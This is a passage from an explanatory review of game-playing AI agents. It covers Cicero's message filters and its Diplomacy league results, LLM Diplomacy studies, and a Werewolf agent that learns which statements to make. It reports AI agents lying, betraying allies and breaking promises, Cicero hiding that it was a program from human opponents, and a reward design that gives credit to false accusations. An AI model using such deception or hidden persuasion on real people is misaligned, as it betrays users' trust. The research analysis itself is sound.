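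| "Good luck in the north." | 40% | 0.186 | kept |
| "Do you think Russia will attack you?" | 35% | 0.189 | kept |
| "Russia looks weak in Warsaw." | 30% | 0.192 | kept |

Cicero samples eight drafts and checks whether their scores differ enough to matter. It applies the filter only if the highest score exceeds the lowest by at least 0.007 (about 5% of an average player's score) or is at least 1.1 times the lowest. Here the gap is 0.039 and the ratio is 1.25, so the drafts meet both thresholds. The ratio test matters only for a player in a weak position, because a 10% gap is smaller than 0.007 only when the lowest score is below 0.07. The researchers chose these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time.

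When the filter applies, Cicero drops the three lowest-scoring drafts and picks one of the other five uniformly at random. In the example, the eight drafts have an average score of 0.175, the remaining five average 0.186, and the top draft scores 0.192. If the scores are right, dropping the bottom three gives about two-thirds of the improvement that always choosing the top draft would give.

If the eight scores ranged only from 0.180 to 0.185, Cicero would ignore them. Differences that small could easily be noise, and Bakhtin and colleagues say they used the threshold to avoid overfitting to such differences.

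### Why Cicero does not send the top draft

The researchers describe their rule as deliberately conservative. They wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much.

The following figures assume that the eight drafts are independent samples with no tied scores. A draft that scores better than only 10% of what the language model would write has a 2.6% chance of passing the filter, because at least three of the other seven must score lower. Cicero sends such a draft about 4% as often as it would without the filter. It sends a median-scoring draft 24% more often and the very best 60% more often. Always sending the highest-scoring draft would make the best drafts eight times as likely and median-scoring ones 94% less likely. Cicero's rule removes most leaks and otherwise leaves the language model's mix of messages nearly intact.

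That restraint seems sensible because the score measures so little. A reassuring remark and a vague threat may affect the listener's next move in the same way but have very different effects three turns later. Because of the winner's curse, the top score is also the one most likely to be inflated by error.

The drawback is that Cicero gains little from a single excellent draft. If one of eight drafts is excellent and the filter applies, Cicero sends it one time in five. When the filter doesn't apply, the value scores have no influence on the choice. The average quality of the drafts therefore matters more for Cicero than for an agent that always sends its top candidate, which is one reason the intents are so important.

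Diplomacy experts compared selected drafts with rejected ones in 127 scenarios where the filter would apply. Excluding pairs in which they had no preference, the experts preferred the selected draft 62% of the time. This is a modest but statistically significant improvement over the 50% expected by chance. The comparison measured only expert opinion, and the messages experts prefer may not win more games.

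Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes a more drastic effect in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Zijlstra recalls that when Cicero was about to betray someone, it would write a set of honest drafts, the strategic filter would reject all of them, and Cicero would stop writing to that player. The published rule can't reject every draft on its own, because it always keeps five out of eight. The other filters may have removed the rest, or Zijlstra may be describing several filters as one. Either way, an agent that selects among drafts can send nothing when none is good enough.

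### Messages that act only through beliefs

Bakhtin and colleagues avoided the simpler design of training one network to read a message and predict the result of the game. As the example of Russia's false thanks showed, some messages in human games accompany good results without causing them. Allies write to each other often and warmly, so a network trained on results might overestimate how much warm messages help a player win.

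In Cicero's scorer, a message can affect the result only by changing the prediction of what the listener will do, which piKL checks against the listener's interests. If a draft asks Germany to give up Munich for nothing, the imitation model may predict that Germany will comply, since people often make requests that they expect others to grant. PiKL then lowers the probability of that move because it is bad for Germany. A promise that is too good to be true loses its effect in the same way.

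The researchers' simulations show that agents without this check can be exploited. They tested a version of Cicero that sent about four times as many messages as the standard one. The extra messages raised its average score from 32.0% to 50.4% against six imitation agents, but only from 14.3% to 15.7% against six copies of the standard Cicero. The imitation agents had learned that players who exchange many friendly messages treat each other well, so an opponent could get good treatment from them just by talking a lot.

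The same assumption leaves out much of what people use Diplomacy messages for. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero modeled only how dialogue affects the current turn's moves, not how it might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The value function can't account for these longer-term effects because its only inputs are the board and the orders. A reassurance that persuades Germany to leave Munich gets the same score whether or not Germany will feel cheated next year, and a friendly message that doesn't change this turn's moves gets no credit for the trust it builds.

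Intents are similarly limited because they describe only moves, so the planner cannot directly make the language model ask a useful question, explain a decision or reveal information at the right time. Cicero does all of these things in its messages, but only because people did them in the training data.

### The other filters

Simpler checks rejected most of the discarded drafts. The largest was a set of 16 classifiers that looked for nonsense. The researchers trained them to tell real human messages from damaged ones, which they made by swapping the names of countries and places, hiding recent messages so that a reply no longer made sense, or having a weaker language model fill in blanked-out words. Some classifiers specialised in detecting wrong numbers, misplaced negations or bad explanations, all of which Cicero's language model was prone to.

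Each of the 16 classifiers has its own threshold, and Cicero drops a draft if any of them flags it. In tournament games this removed 53% of drafts. On a set of 362 messages that experts had labelled, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense. Filtering could have favoured bland messages, since a draft that only reads "ok" can hardly be wrong, but among messages of at least 30 characters the median length fell by only 1.7%.

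A second check compares the draft with Cicero's intent. The imitation model estimates the probability of Cicero's planned move before and after the draft, and Cicero drops the draft if it lowers that probability by more than 0.005. This check removed 18.78% of drafts in live games. In an earlier set of 1,013 messages, only 20 contradicted the plan. The check caught 65% of those but also removed 24% of the others, so most of the messages it removed did not contradict the plan. One expert who reviewed its choices thought the dialogue improved anyway, because many of those messages were dull.

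This check favours drafts that make Cicero's plan look more likely, but the value-based filter penalises those drafts if the listener could use the information. The two usually agree on messages to an ally, but a message to the victim of a planned attack has to fit the plan without revealing it to satisfy both. People disagree about whether the messages that pass count as honest.

Further rules removed word-for-word repetitions, offensive language and a second very short message in a row. They also blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", because the language model tended to invent facts about a personal life. In a sample of 1,330 raw drafts, rules of this kind removed about 15%.

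Cicero had to write and check its messages quickly. Each message took 10 to 30 seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors, and Cicero used a separate machine for each of its six conversations.

### The league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy.net between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. It faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. The researchers did not tell its opponents during the games that they were playing a program, and none of them wrote an in-game message suggesting that they had noticed.

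Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with the 14.3% that seven equal players would average. The other players averaged 12.4%, but that is a less useful comparison because it follows from Cicero's own score, since six opponents share whatever Cicero doesn't win. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

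These results measure the whole system, so they don't show how much of the success came from the messages. In the paper's supplement, the researchers counted the support moves between Cicero and other players in which the supported unit made the expected move. Cicero averaged 2.60 of these per game, while the orders it had planned at the start of each turn, before anyone spoke, would have produced 2.08. Negotiation therefore improved Cicero's coordination by about a quarter, but people still coordinated better with each other, averaging 3.51. Some of the improvement must come from Cicero listening and changing its own orders, rather than from persuading others to change theirs. Later researchers studied the effect of its messages more directly.

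Simulated games also don't show how much the value-based filter contributed to Cicero's score, because none of the reported simulations removed only that filter. Against six imitation agents, Cicero scored 35.8% without its nonsense filters and 35.5% without intents or any filters, slightly more than the full system's 32.0%. The versions with fewer filters sent more messages, and the imitation agents responded to the number of messages. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that such opponents are a poor test of message content.

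Five-minute negotiations may also have helped Cicero. It sometimes contradicted itself, and the researchers suspect that opponents overlooked this because people in a hurry make similar mistakes. In slower games, players write longer messages and make more detailed plans, which would make errors easier to notice.

### Language models at the Diplomacy table since Cicero

Later research has mostly moved away from Cicero's large collection of specialised models. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to make strategic decisions in Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) uses no game-specific training. Its software describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and prompts an ordinary language model for both messages and orders, with no separate scorer to choose among drafts.

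Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The score adds up the years survived, the supply centres held at the end and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points, followed by Kimi K2 with 40.6, while Gemma 3 12B scored 29.4. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Since the models played only against other models, their results can't be compared with Cicero's league score.

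Negotiation did not always help the better planner. When Duffy and colleagues switched it off, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, a significant difference, but with negotiation the lead was only 0.65 points. They suggest that o3's good relations with other powers made it less likely to take their territory. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) also found that negotiation often had counterintuitive effects on strong planners such as OpenAI's earlier model o1, and that most of the models tested lacked the flexibility of skilled human negotiators.

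Language models without a planner that ties messages to moves often failed to do what they had promised. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out promises in eight games per model and check them against the next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. The models most often broke promises to support another player's unit or join an attack (60% to 78%), but kept promises to stay out of someone's way more often. They may have broken some promises through incompetence, since they often got their orders wrong and the judge also counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The judgments were only moderately consistent when the researchers repeated them.

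Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reports that the most successful models in a public contest lied to and betrayed their fellow players. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that most research of this kind has concentrated on who wins and paid less attention to the negotiations themselves. O'Neill (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, introduced a related game of conquest and released a dataset of over 1,100 games, with more than 16,000 private conversations between players.

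## A Werewolf agent that learns which statement to make: design

Cicero plans its moves on a board and writes messages to fit them. Werewolf has no board, and a player's strategy is mostly in what they say, so the agent built by Xu and colleagues chooses among complete statements. A language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, infers who is probably lying and drafts three statements, and a much smaller network trained by reinforcement learning picks one. The same network also chooses the agent's votes and night actions.

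### Knowing the odds without playing them

Xu and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to introduce the problem. They asked GPT-4 to reason about the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, and then to choose a move. GPT-4 reasoned correctly that it should play each option a third of the time, but it favoured rock. An opponent who notices this can play paper. As a hypothetical example, if GPT-4 played rock 60% of the time and the other two 20% each, an opponent who always played paper would win three games for every one they lost.

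The same bias can lose a game of Werewolf. Suppose only a Werewolf, the Seer and the Doctor are left, and all three know each other's roles. The Werewolf wins by killing either of the others that night, but if the Doctor protects the right player, the Seer and Doctor will vote the Werewolf out in the morning. When Xu and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo this choice ten times, it attacked the Doctor nine times. If the Doctor knows that the Werewolf does this with probability q, protecting the likelier target limits the Werewolf's chance of winning to the smaller of q and 1 − q. That chance is 50% at q = 0.5 and 10% at q = 0.9. Statements were also predictable, as Werewolves tended to avoid attention and Seers hesitated to share what they knew.

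Newer models have the same problem. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability. When that probability was 49%, they answered "0" almost every time. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes output more random, had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, even at the maximum setting. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024) describes a model that could not play the equilibrium even when the prompt asked for it.

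Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ. The matching player should choose each option half the time. With reasoning switched on and a large prize for matching on one option, the models chose that option in at least 95% of replies. In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium and then argued for a single choice. When Foster told the models which probabilities to use, a random-number tool cut their average error from 16–19 percentage points to 1–3. When they had to find the probabilities themselves, some models often ignored the tool.

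Foster thus separates choosing the right probabilities from drawing at random from them. Xu and colleagues use a trained network for the first task and ordinary program code for the second, so the language model does neither. Nobody can calculate the right probabilities for a Werewolf discussion in advance, so the network has to learn them from play.

### Deciding whom to believe

Before it acts, the agent sorts its information. It treats its own role, its secret actions, the morning announcements and the votes as facts. It labels anything another player has said as a potential truth or a potential deception, depending on how reliable the speaker seems.

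To judge that, the language model writes down four things about each player: its reasoning, the player's most likely role, a confidence from 5 (a guess) to 10 (certain), and the items of information that support the conclusion. A simple rule turns the role and the confidence into a reliability score from 1 to 10:

- For a suspected Werewolf, reliability is 11 minus the confidence, so it is at most 6.
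- For any other role, reliability equals the confidence.
- If the model answers "Uncertain", reliability is 6.

The agent treats a statement as a potential truth only if the speaker's reliability is above 6. It therefore treats everything said by a player it is uncertain about, or suspects even slightly of being a Werewolf, as potential deception.

The agent sorts new statements by the old reliability scores, the language model revises its deductions, and the agent sorts the statements again based on those deductions. It also deletes any statement that the model never cites as evidence. This keeps the most important information, such as the result of the Seer's own check, from getting lost in small talk. However, the agent may delete a remark that would have become revealing two days later. A mistake can also reinforce itself, because once the agent suspects the real Seer, its next prompt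 lists the Seer's report as a potential deception.

In one game with six people, the agent was the Doctor. A Werewolf claimed to be the Seer and said, truthfully, that the agent was not a Werewolf. The agent believed the claim, urged the others to vote out the real Seer, and protected the Werewolf that night. It changed its mind only the next day. The selector can do little about errors like this because all three drafts are based on the same deductions.

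### Writing three different drafts

The prompt for the drafts includes the sorted information and the deductions. For votes and night actions, the language model generates three options in a single reply. For statements, it writes one draft per call, each meant to be strategically different from those before it. Xu and colleagues found that separate calls produced better and more varied statements, although they required three calls instead of one. They stopped at three because a fourth or fifth option added much less variety. Sometimes only three options exist. For example, when five players are alive and two are Werewolves, the Werewolves have only three possible victims.

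The drafts are free text, so they can express strategies that Cicero's intents cannot, because those intents describe only moves. For example, when a fellow Werewolf is accused, the agent can defend its partner, join the accusation or change the subject.

The language model never changes, which limits what the agent can say. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same first author, acknowledges that the earlier design corrects bias among the drafts but does not solve the problem of coverage.

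Each draft comes with reasoning that the other players don't hear. Player 4, the Werewolf in the example, suspects that player 1 is the Seer, and the reasoning behind the first draft is that getting player 1 voted out would make later nights easier. The second draft is meant to confuse the others by turning attention to players 2 and 3. In the third, player 4 plans to stay quiet so that the others start to suspect each other.

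The language model writes its reasoning and its statement in the same reply, and sometimes mixes them up. It may tell the other players that it is a Werewolf because it has just reasoned as one. Xu and colleagues suggest preventing this by using separate calls for the reasoning and the statement. In the agent they built, the selector has to learn to avoid such drafts.

### The selector

The selector works with numbers, so the text has to be converted first. An embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, turns each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers, called a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The selector has three kinds of input:

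- **The situation in words:** the sorted information and the deductions, embedded as one passage.
- **The situation in figures:** 246 numbers that record the agent's identity and role, the round and phase, who is alive, the agent's night actions, the deaths, every vote over three rounds, and the deduced role and confidence for each player. A small network converts these into another vector.
- **The drafts:** three vectors, one for each draft together with its private reasoning.

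A self-attention network then adjusts each of the five vectors by adding a weighted mix of information from the whole set, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. A draft's score can therefore depend on the other drafts. For example, a vague accusation might score well beside two accidental confessions but poorly beside a clever lie.

The network isn't given the order of the drafts, so reordering them doesn't change any draft's probability. A language model that chooses from a list can be influenced by the order. In a version of Foster's game where the two options were equally good, all six models picked the first one listed at least 96% of the time when playing the matching role.

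Next, the network averages the two situation vectors into a single vector s and compares it with the vector cᵢ of each draft:

zᵢ = s · cᵢ / √d,

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The product s · cᵢ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point in similar directions. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries, keeps the scores moderate. The scores zᵢ are called logits, and P(i) is the probability that the agent sends draft i. With invented logits for player 4's three drafts, the calculation looks like this:

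| Draft | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the Seer and accuse player 1 | 1.2 | 3.32 | 61% |
| Cast suspicion on players 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 1.49 | 28% |
| Listen for now | −0.5 | 0.61 | 11% |

Unlike the scores in CHAI and Cicero, these logits don't predict how the game will end. Only the gaps between them matter, so adding 5 to all three would change nothing. This suits a game in which a player has to be unpredictable. If the best strategy at equilibrium is to bluff 70% of the time and stay quiet 30%, both options must have the same expected result, because otherwise the player would do better to use only one of them. A scorer that predicted results would therefore rate them equally and give no basis for bluffing more often, while logits can represent the 70:30 split directly.

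Because each draft's vector includes the private reasoning, two drafts with identical spoken words could get different probabilities. If player 4 sends the third draft, the other players hear only a polite wish to listen, but the selector has also scored the plan to sow doubt by keeping quiet. The reasoning may help the selector by making a statement's purpose clear, but it also makes the selector harder to interpret. A high score could mean that certain words persuade listeners, or only that certain plans tend to accompany wins. An accidental confession may also be harder to detect, since a Werewolf's private reasoning often mentions being a Werewolf anyway.

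### Training against a population

Xu and colleagues first trained the selector to imitate language-model agents that had the role deductions but wrote only one action at a time. This gave it a reasonable starting point, though it probably also gave it the language model's biases. They then trained it for 10 million steps with MAPPO, a multi-player version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

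Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, describe how MAPPO trains both a policy, which here is the selector, and a value function. PPO adjusts the policy in small steps, making choices more likely if they turned out better than the value function predicted and less likely if they turned out worse. With the setting Xu and colleagues used, once the probability of a successful choice has risen by a fifth, say from 10% to 12%, raising it further on the same batch of games does not improve the training objective.

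The value function is needed only during training, so it can use information that players don't have, which in Werewolf could include everyone's true role. But the value function Xu and colleagues describe takes the same vector s as the selector, so it appears to use only information the player has. Yu and colleagues call this variant independent PPO. They tested it and the variant with extra information only in cooperative games where all players share one reward, so their good results may not carry over to a game with two opposing teams.

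In each training game, four of the seven seats use the current selector. Each of the other three uses one policy, drawn at random from a population, for the whole game. The population starts with six language-model agents, each with a fixed style of play. The three Werewolf styles are a quiet follower, an active contributor who pretends to hunt for Werewolves, and an aggressive accuser who spreads chaos. The three village styles are a secretive player who hides their role, a proactive player who reveals it after learning something important, and a player with no special instructions. As training goes on, past versions of the selector join the population.

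The variety is meant to keep the selector from cycling through the same strategies. Suppose it learns to make bold Seer claims and its copies learn to distrust them. Quiet Werewolves then do better, so the copies learn to suspect silence, and bold claims start to work again. As in rock-paper-scissors, an agent could keep beating its latest version without getting better overall. When old versions and fixed styles stay in the game, the selector has to do well against all of them.

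The selector also has to cooperate with players it doesn't control. If roles are dealt at random, then in four games out of seven, one Werewolf uses the current selector and the other comes from the population.

Still, the population is less varied than its list of styles suggests, because Xu and colleagues used no human games in training and gpt-3.5-turbo wrote all the drafts. The selector therefore learned which statements work on players who talk and reason like that model. The early negotiation bots had a similar problem when they practised against a simulated partner that gave in too easily.

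### How credit reaches a statement

Most of the reward comes from winning, but Xu and colleagues added smaller shaping rewards, which speed up training by giving feedback before the game ends.

| Event | Werewolves | Village side |
|---|---|---|
| Winning or losing the game | +100 or −100 | +100 or −100 |
| Werewolves kill a player | +5 | −5 |
| Doctor saves the victim | −5 | +5 for the Doctor |
| Seer finds a Werewolf | −2 | +2 for the Seer |
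| Vote removes a Werewolf | −5 | +5 |
| Vote removes anyone else | +5 | −5 |
| Villager votes for a Werewolf | −1 | +1 for the voter |
| Villager votes for anyone else | +1 | −1 for the voter |

In the last two rows, "villager" means anyone on the village side. The paper prints −5 for the village side when the vote removes a Werewolf, which is almost certainly a misprint. Xu, Gu and colleagues award +5 for eliminating an opponent.

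Agents get no reward for speaking, and no reward depends on whether a statement is true. A statement can gain credit only from what happens afterwards, starting with that day's vote. The voting rewards favour persuasive Werewolves, who get a point for every villager who votes for the wrong player. A Seer who persuades three villagers to vote for a Werewolf gets nothing for their individual votes, only the 5 points if that Werewolf is voted out. Similarly, if the Doctor saves a Seer who asked for protection, the Doctor gets the 5 points and the Seer benefits only by staying alive.

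Generalized advantage estimation carries these rewards back to earlier decisions. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define it in two steps:

δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward that follows decision t, and V(sₜ) is the value function's estimate just before that decision. The difference δₜ measures how much better things went than expected. The advantage Aₜ, the credit for decision t, is the sum of δₜ and all later differences, with less weight on later ones. Xu and colleagues set γ and λ to 0.95, so each further decision multiplies the weight by about 0.90.

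Suppose player 4 falsely claims to be the Seer and accuses player 1 on the first day. Player 1 votes against player 4, but the three other villagers vote against player 1, who is eliminated. The Werewolves get 3 − 1 + 5 = 7 points, not counting points from their own votes. That night they kill another player and win, which earns them 5 + 100 = 105 points. The calculation below shows the credit for the lie, using invented value estimates and treating each of player 4's decisions as one step.

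| Decision | Estimate before | Reward after | Next estimate | Surprise δ | Weight | Credit to the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 20 | 0 | 40 | 18.0 | 1 | 18.0 |
| Vote | 40 | 7 | 85 | 47.8 | 0.90 | 43.1 |
| Night kill | 85 | 105 | game over | 20.0 | 0.81 | 16.3 |

The total is about 77. The first 18 points come before anyone has voted, because the other players' replies have already improved the Werewolves' prospects. PPO then makes the false accusation more likely in similar situations. The initial push on each draft's logit is proportional to the advantage times a factor, which is 1 − P for the draft the agent sent and −P for each of the others. With the probabilities above, the factors are 0.39 for the accusation, −0.28 for the diversion and −0.11 for listening.

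The lie gets this credit whether or not it caused the votes. As Schulman and colleagues point out, the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of earlier and later ones. Perhaps the villagers already distrusted player 1 and would have voted the same way if player 4 had said nothing. Over many games, the selector can learn that staying quiet works just as well in that situation, because both drafts will earn similar credit. An accurate value function makes this easier to learn. If the villagers are already likely to vote out player 1, its estimate is high before the statement, so the lie earns little credit.

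## A Werewolf agent that learns which statement to make: results

The trained selector made the Werewolf agent win more often, but the experiments do not show that choosing statements contributed much to the improvement. Xu and colleagues mostly tested altered versions of the agent against the full one. When full agents fill all seven seats, the village side wins 30% of games and the Werewolves win 70%, an average of 50% over the two sides. An altered agent that plays as well as the full agent should therefore also average 50%.

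### The tournament

The full agent played a round-robin tournament with four others. In each pairing, copies of one agent filled the five village seats and copies of another filled the two Werewolf seats for 100 games. Three of the four opponents were prompted language models. ReAct reasons and acts directly from the raw game record. ReCon, originally a method for the hidden-role game Avalon, makes a plan from its own point of view and then revises it from the other players'. Concurrent, named because its developers were working on Werewolf at the same time, retrieves key information with fixed rules and reflects on past games.

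The fourth opponent, Atomic, chooses an act before choosing its words, an idea that Xu and colleagues took from Cicero. A policy trained by reinforcement learning picks one of 13 acts, and a language model writes a statement to match. Seven of the acts target a particular player, four claim a role, and the other two are staying idle and keeping one's role secret.

The full agent had the best results in both roles, whichever agent it faced. If all five agents were equally good, a given agent would have the best record as the villagers against all five sets of Werewolves only about once in 3,000 tournaments, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

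The tournament is weaker evidence about the cause. The three prompted agents lacked the full agent's procedure for deducing roles as well as its drafts and selector, and Xu and colleagues had to adapt two of them to their version of the game. Atomic is the closest comparison because it also combines a language model with a trained policy. Xu and colleagues think it lost because its acts are too coarse. For example, when a fellow Werewolf is accused, none of the 13 acts reliably produces a defence. This particular list has no act for supporting anyone, and a better list might do much better. Xu, Gu and colleagues later tested a more flexible design with the full agent as a baseline.

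The paper is also inconsistent about what Atomic's policy reads. The main text mentions only the raw game record, while an appendix lists the sorted information and the role deductions. If the main text is right, the missing role deductions could explain some of Atomic's deficit.

### What the selector adds

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a system to see how much its performance depends on that part. Xu and colleagues removed three parts of their agent one after another and played each reduced version against the full one.

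| Version | Wins as village side | Wins as Werewolves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Language model chooses among the drafts | 23% | 61% | 42% |
| Language model writes only one option | 22% | 61% | 41.5% |
| No role deductions either | 16% | 54% | 35% |

Replacing the selector with the language model's own choice lowers performance by 8 points on average. When the model chooses for itself, reducing the number of drafts from three to one makes almost no difference, because extra drafts are of little use to an agent that can't recognise the good one. Xu and colleagues explain that the model has the same bias when it chooses as when it writes.

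The reliability of these differences depends on the number of games, which the paper doesn't state for the ablations. Where it gives a number, each win rate comes from 100 games. With 100 independent games and a true win rate of 30%, the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70/100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so an observed rate will often be off by 4 or 5 percentage points by chance.

The paper prints an error in brackets after most of its win rates, such as 0.30 (0.03), without defining it. These errors are too small to be ordinary standard errors for 100 games. For example, one rate of 0.14, measured over 100 games, has a bracketed error of 0.01, but its standard error would be 0.035. The bracketed errors may describe the variation among a few repeated runs, or some of the rates may come from more games than the text suggests. Assuming 100 games per rate is the cautious choice.

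On that assumption, the average over both sides has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The version without the selector is 8 points below 50%. A gap that large would arise by chance in just over one in a hundred experiments, so the selector as a whole probably helps.

Smaller ablations are less conclusive. A selector trained by pure self-play, without the varied population of opponents, won 26% as the village side and 66% as Werewolves. Its average of 46% is only 1.2 standard errors below 50%. Xu and colleagues also simplified the role deductions. The average fell to 47.5% without the list of evidence, then to 45.5% without the written reasoning as well, and to 42.5% when the agent also stopped rating reliability. Each change lowered the average, as expected, but 100 games are too few to measure the effect of any single step.

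### Choosing statements, and choosing everything else

The selector chooses votes and night actions as well as statements, so its total effect doesn't show whether it picks good statements. Xu and colleagues tested this with a version that used the selector only for votes and night actions.

| What the selector chooses | Wins as village side | Wins as Werewolves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 30% | 70% | 50% |
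| Votes and night actions | 28% | 66% | 47% |
| Nothing | 22% | 61% | 41.5% |

Learned selection of statements appears to add 2 points for the village side and 4 for the Werewolves, but the standard errors of these differences are 6.4 and 6.6 points, so both gains could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues explain the difference between the sides by saying that villagers can simply be honest, while Werewolves have to invent convincing stories. That is plausible, but these results are too imprecise to support it.

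Averaging over the two sides gives a more precise test, because the full agent's average against itself is exactly 50%. The estimated gain is 3 points with a standard error of 3.3, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +9 points. Choosing statements may therefore have no effect or account for the selector's whole effect. Xu and colleagues would have needed roughly 930 games on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points.

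The comparison also changes two things at once, because the version without learned statement selection writes only one statement and so loses both the selector and the extra drafts. This probably matters little, since extra drafts gave almost no benefit without a selector in the earlier ablation.

The 5.5 points that seem to come from choosing votes and night actions are uncertain too, with a standard error of 4.6. Here, however, Xu and colleagues have more direct evidence. They compared the choices of the full agent with those of a language model that had the role deductions but wrote a single action:

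- On the first night, the language model's Werewolves clearly preferred to kill player 0, which a Doctor could exploit. The full agent chose its victims almost uniformly.
- The language model's Doctor protected itself 62% of the time on the first night, and the full agent's did so 94% of the time. If the Werewolves pick a victim at random, protecting oneself works with probability 1/5. Protecting someone else works with probability 2/15, because that player may be a Werewolf.
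- When two players claimed to be the Seer, the language model's Villagers abstained 69% of the time. The full agent's abstained much less often and were more likely to vote for the false Seer than the real one.

In each of these decisions, the agent picks from a short list of options without saying anything, and in two of them the best strategy is easy to work out. Xu and colleagues don't report a similar before-and-after comparison for anything the agent says.

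The village side relies heavily on communication. When Xu and colleagues removed it, the village's win rate fell from 30% to 6%, about what villagers could achieve by voting at random. If the Doctor never saves anyone and each day's vote removes a random survivor, the village must vote out one Werewolf on the first day (probability 1/3) and the other on the second (probability 1/4), so it wins one game in twelve, or about 8%.

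The large effect of silence is compatible with a small effect of selection. The Seer's discoveries can help the others only if the Seer reports them, and a plain report may provide most of that help. If all three of the Seer's drafts contain the report, it hardly matters which one the agent sends.

### More drafts and other language models

Xu and colleagues stopped at three drafts because further ones added less variety. They measured variety by converting the drafts to vectors and taking the distance from the newest draft to the closest earlier one.

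Some of that decline comes from the measure itself. As a set grows, each new draft is compared with more drafts, so the nearest one tends to be closer even if the language model's drafts are as varied as before. Distance between vectors also reflects wording and topic, so two statements can be far apart and still have the same effect on a vote. The experiment did not measure win rates for different numbers of drafts, so a fifth draft might still help.

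The selector's input is vectors made from text, so it can work with drafts from any language model. Xu and colleagues trained the selector with gpt-3.5-turbo, then attached it to three other models without further training. Each version played 100 games against the full agent.

| Language model | Win rate when it chooses its own actions | Win rate with the selector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23% | 35% |
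| LLaMA-7B | 14% | 19% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 11% | 21% |

No single row is conclusive, but the average gain is 9 points with a standard error of about 3, so the selector probably does transfer. It also seemed to help in games with six players (from 18% to 23%) and eight players (from 27% to 30%), although these gains are within sampling error.

This is good evidence that the selector did not merely learn the quirks of one model's writing. However, the opponents were still full agents running on gpt-3.5-turbo, so the test changed which model wrote the statements but not which model they had to persuade. A selector that had learned which statements sway gpt-3.5-turbo would pass this test. The gains also come partly from votes and night actions, which don't depend on persuasion.

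### Playing with people

Xu and colleagues tested the agent on new listeners in games with 160 people. Twenty of them each played ten games with six copies of the full agent, five games on the village side and five as a Werewolf. The other 140 formed 20 teams of seven, and each team played 30 games. The full agent replaced one person in ten of each team's games, and a language model with role deductions but no drafts or selector replaced one person in another ten. All seven players were human in the remaining ten. The participants knew which players were AI agents and were warned in the consent form that the agents might lie.

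| Player in the seventh seat | Village side, with six agents | Werewolf, with six agents | Village side, with six people | Werewolf, with six people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 25% | 61% | 29% | 54% |
| Full agent | 30% | 70% | 36% | 67% |
| Person | 28% | 67% | 38% | 66% |

Each figure is the share of 100 games won by that player's side. In games with people, the full agent won 10 percentage points more often on average than the language model alone, about twice the standard error. Games played by the same team aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Still, this is the best evidence that the agent's advantage extends beyond the kind of player it trained with. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the agent's statements from that of its votes and night actions.

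Xu and colleagues conclude that the agent plays at human level. When it played with people, its results were nearly the same as a person's, but the 95% confidence interval for the average difference extends about 9 points in each direction. One player also has limited influence on a team's result, so an agent that contributed somewhat less than the person it replaced could easily go unnoticed, especially on a village side with four other members. The participants were paid volunteers fluent in English, and Xu and colleagues do not describe them as experts.

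The participants knew which players were AIs, and it is hard to tell how this affected the results. They may have ignored an agent's accusations because they thought it unreliable, or they may have been slower to suspect it of a subtle plan. A trial that hid which players were AIs, as Cicero's league games did, would avoid both effects.

An earlier version of the paper describes another trial, meant to test whether people learn to exploit the agent. In it, 80 people each played ten games in a row with six agents. Xu and colleagues report that people's results stayed relatively even over the ten games against the full agent but steadily improved against the reduced versions. The figures below, averaged separately over the first five and last five games, only partly support that conclusion.

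| Opponent | People on the village side | People as Werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 22% → 32% | 58% → 68% |
| Language model chooses among the drafts | 30% → 42% | 66% → 76% |
| Language model alone, without deductions | 32% → 52% | 74% → 86% |

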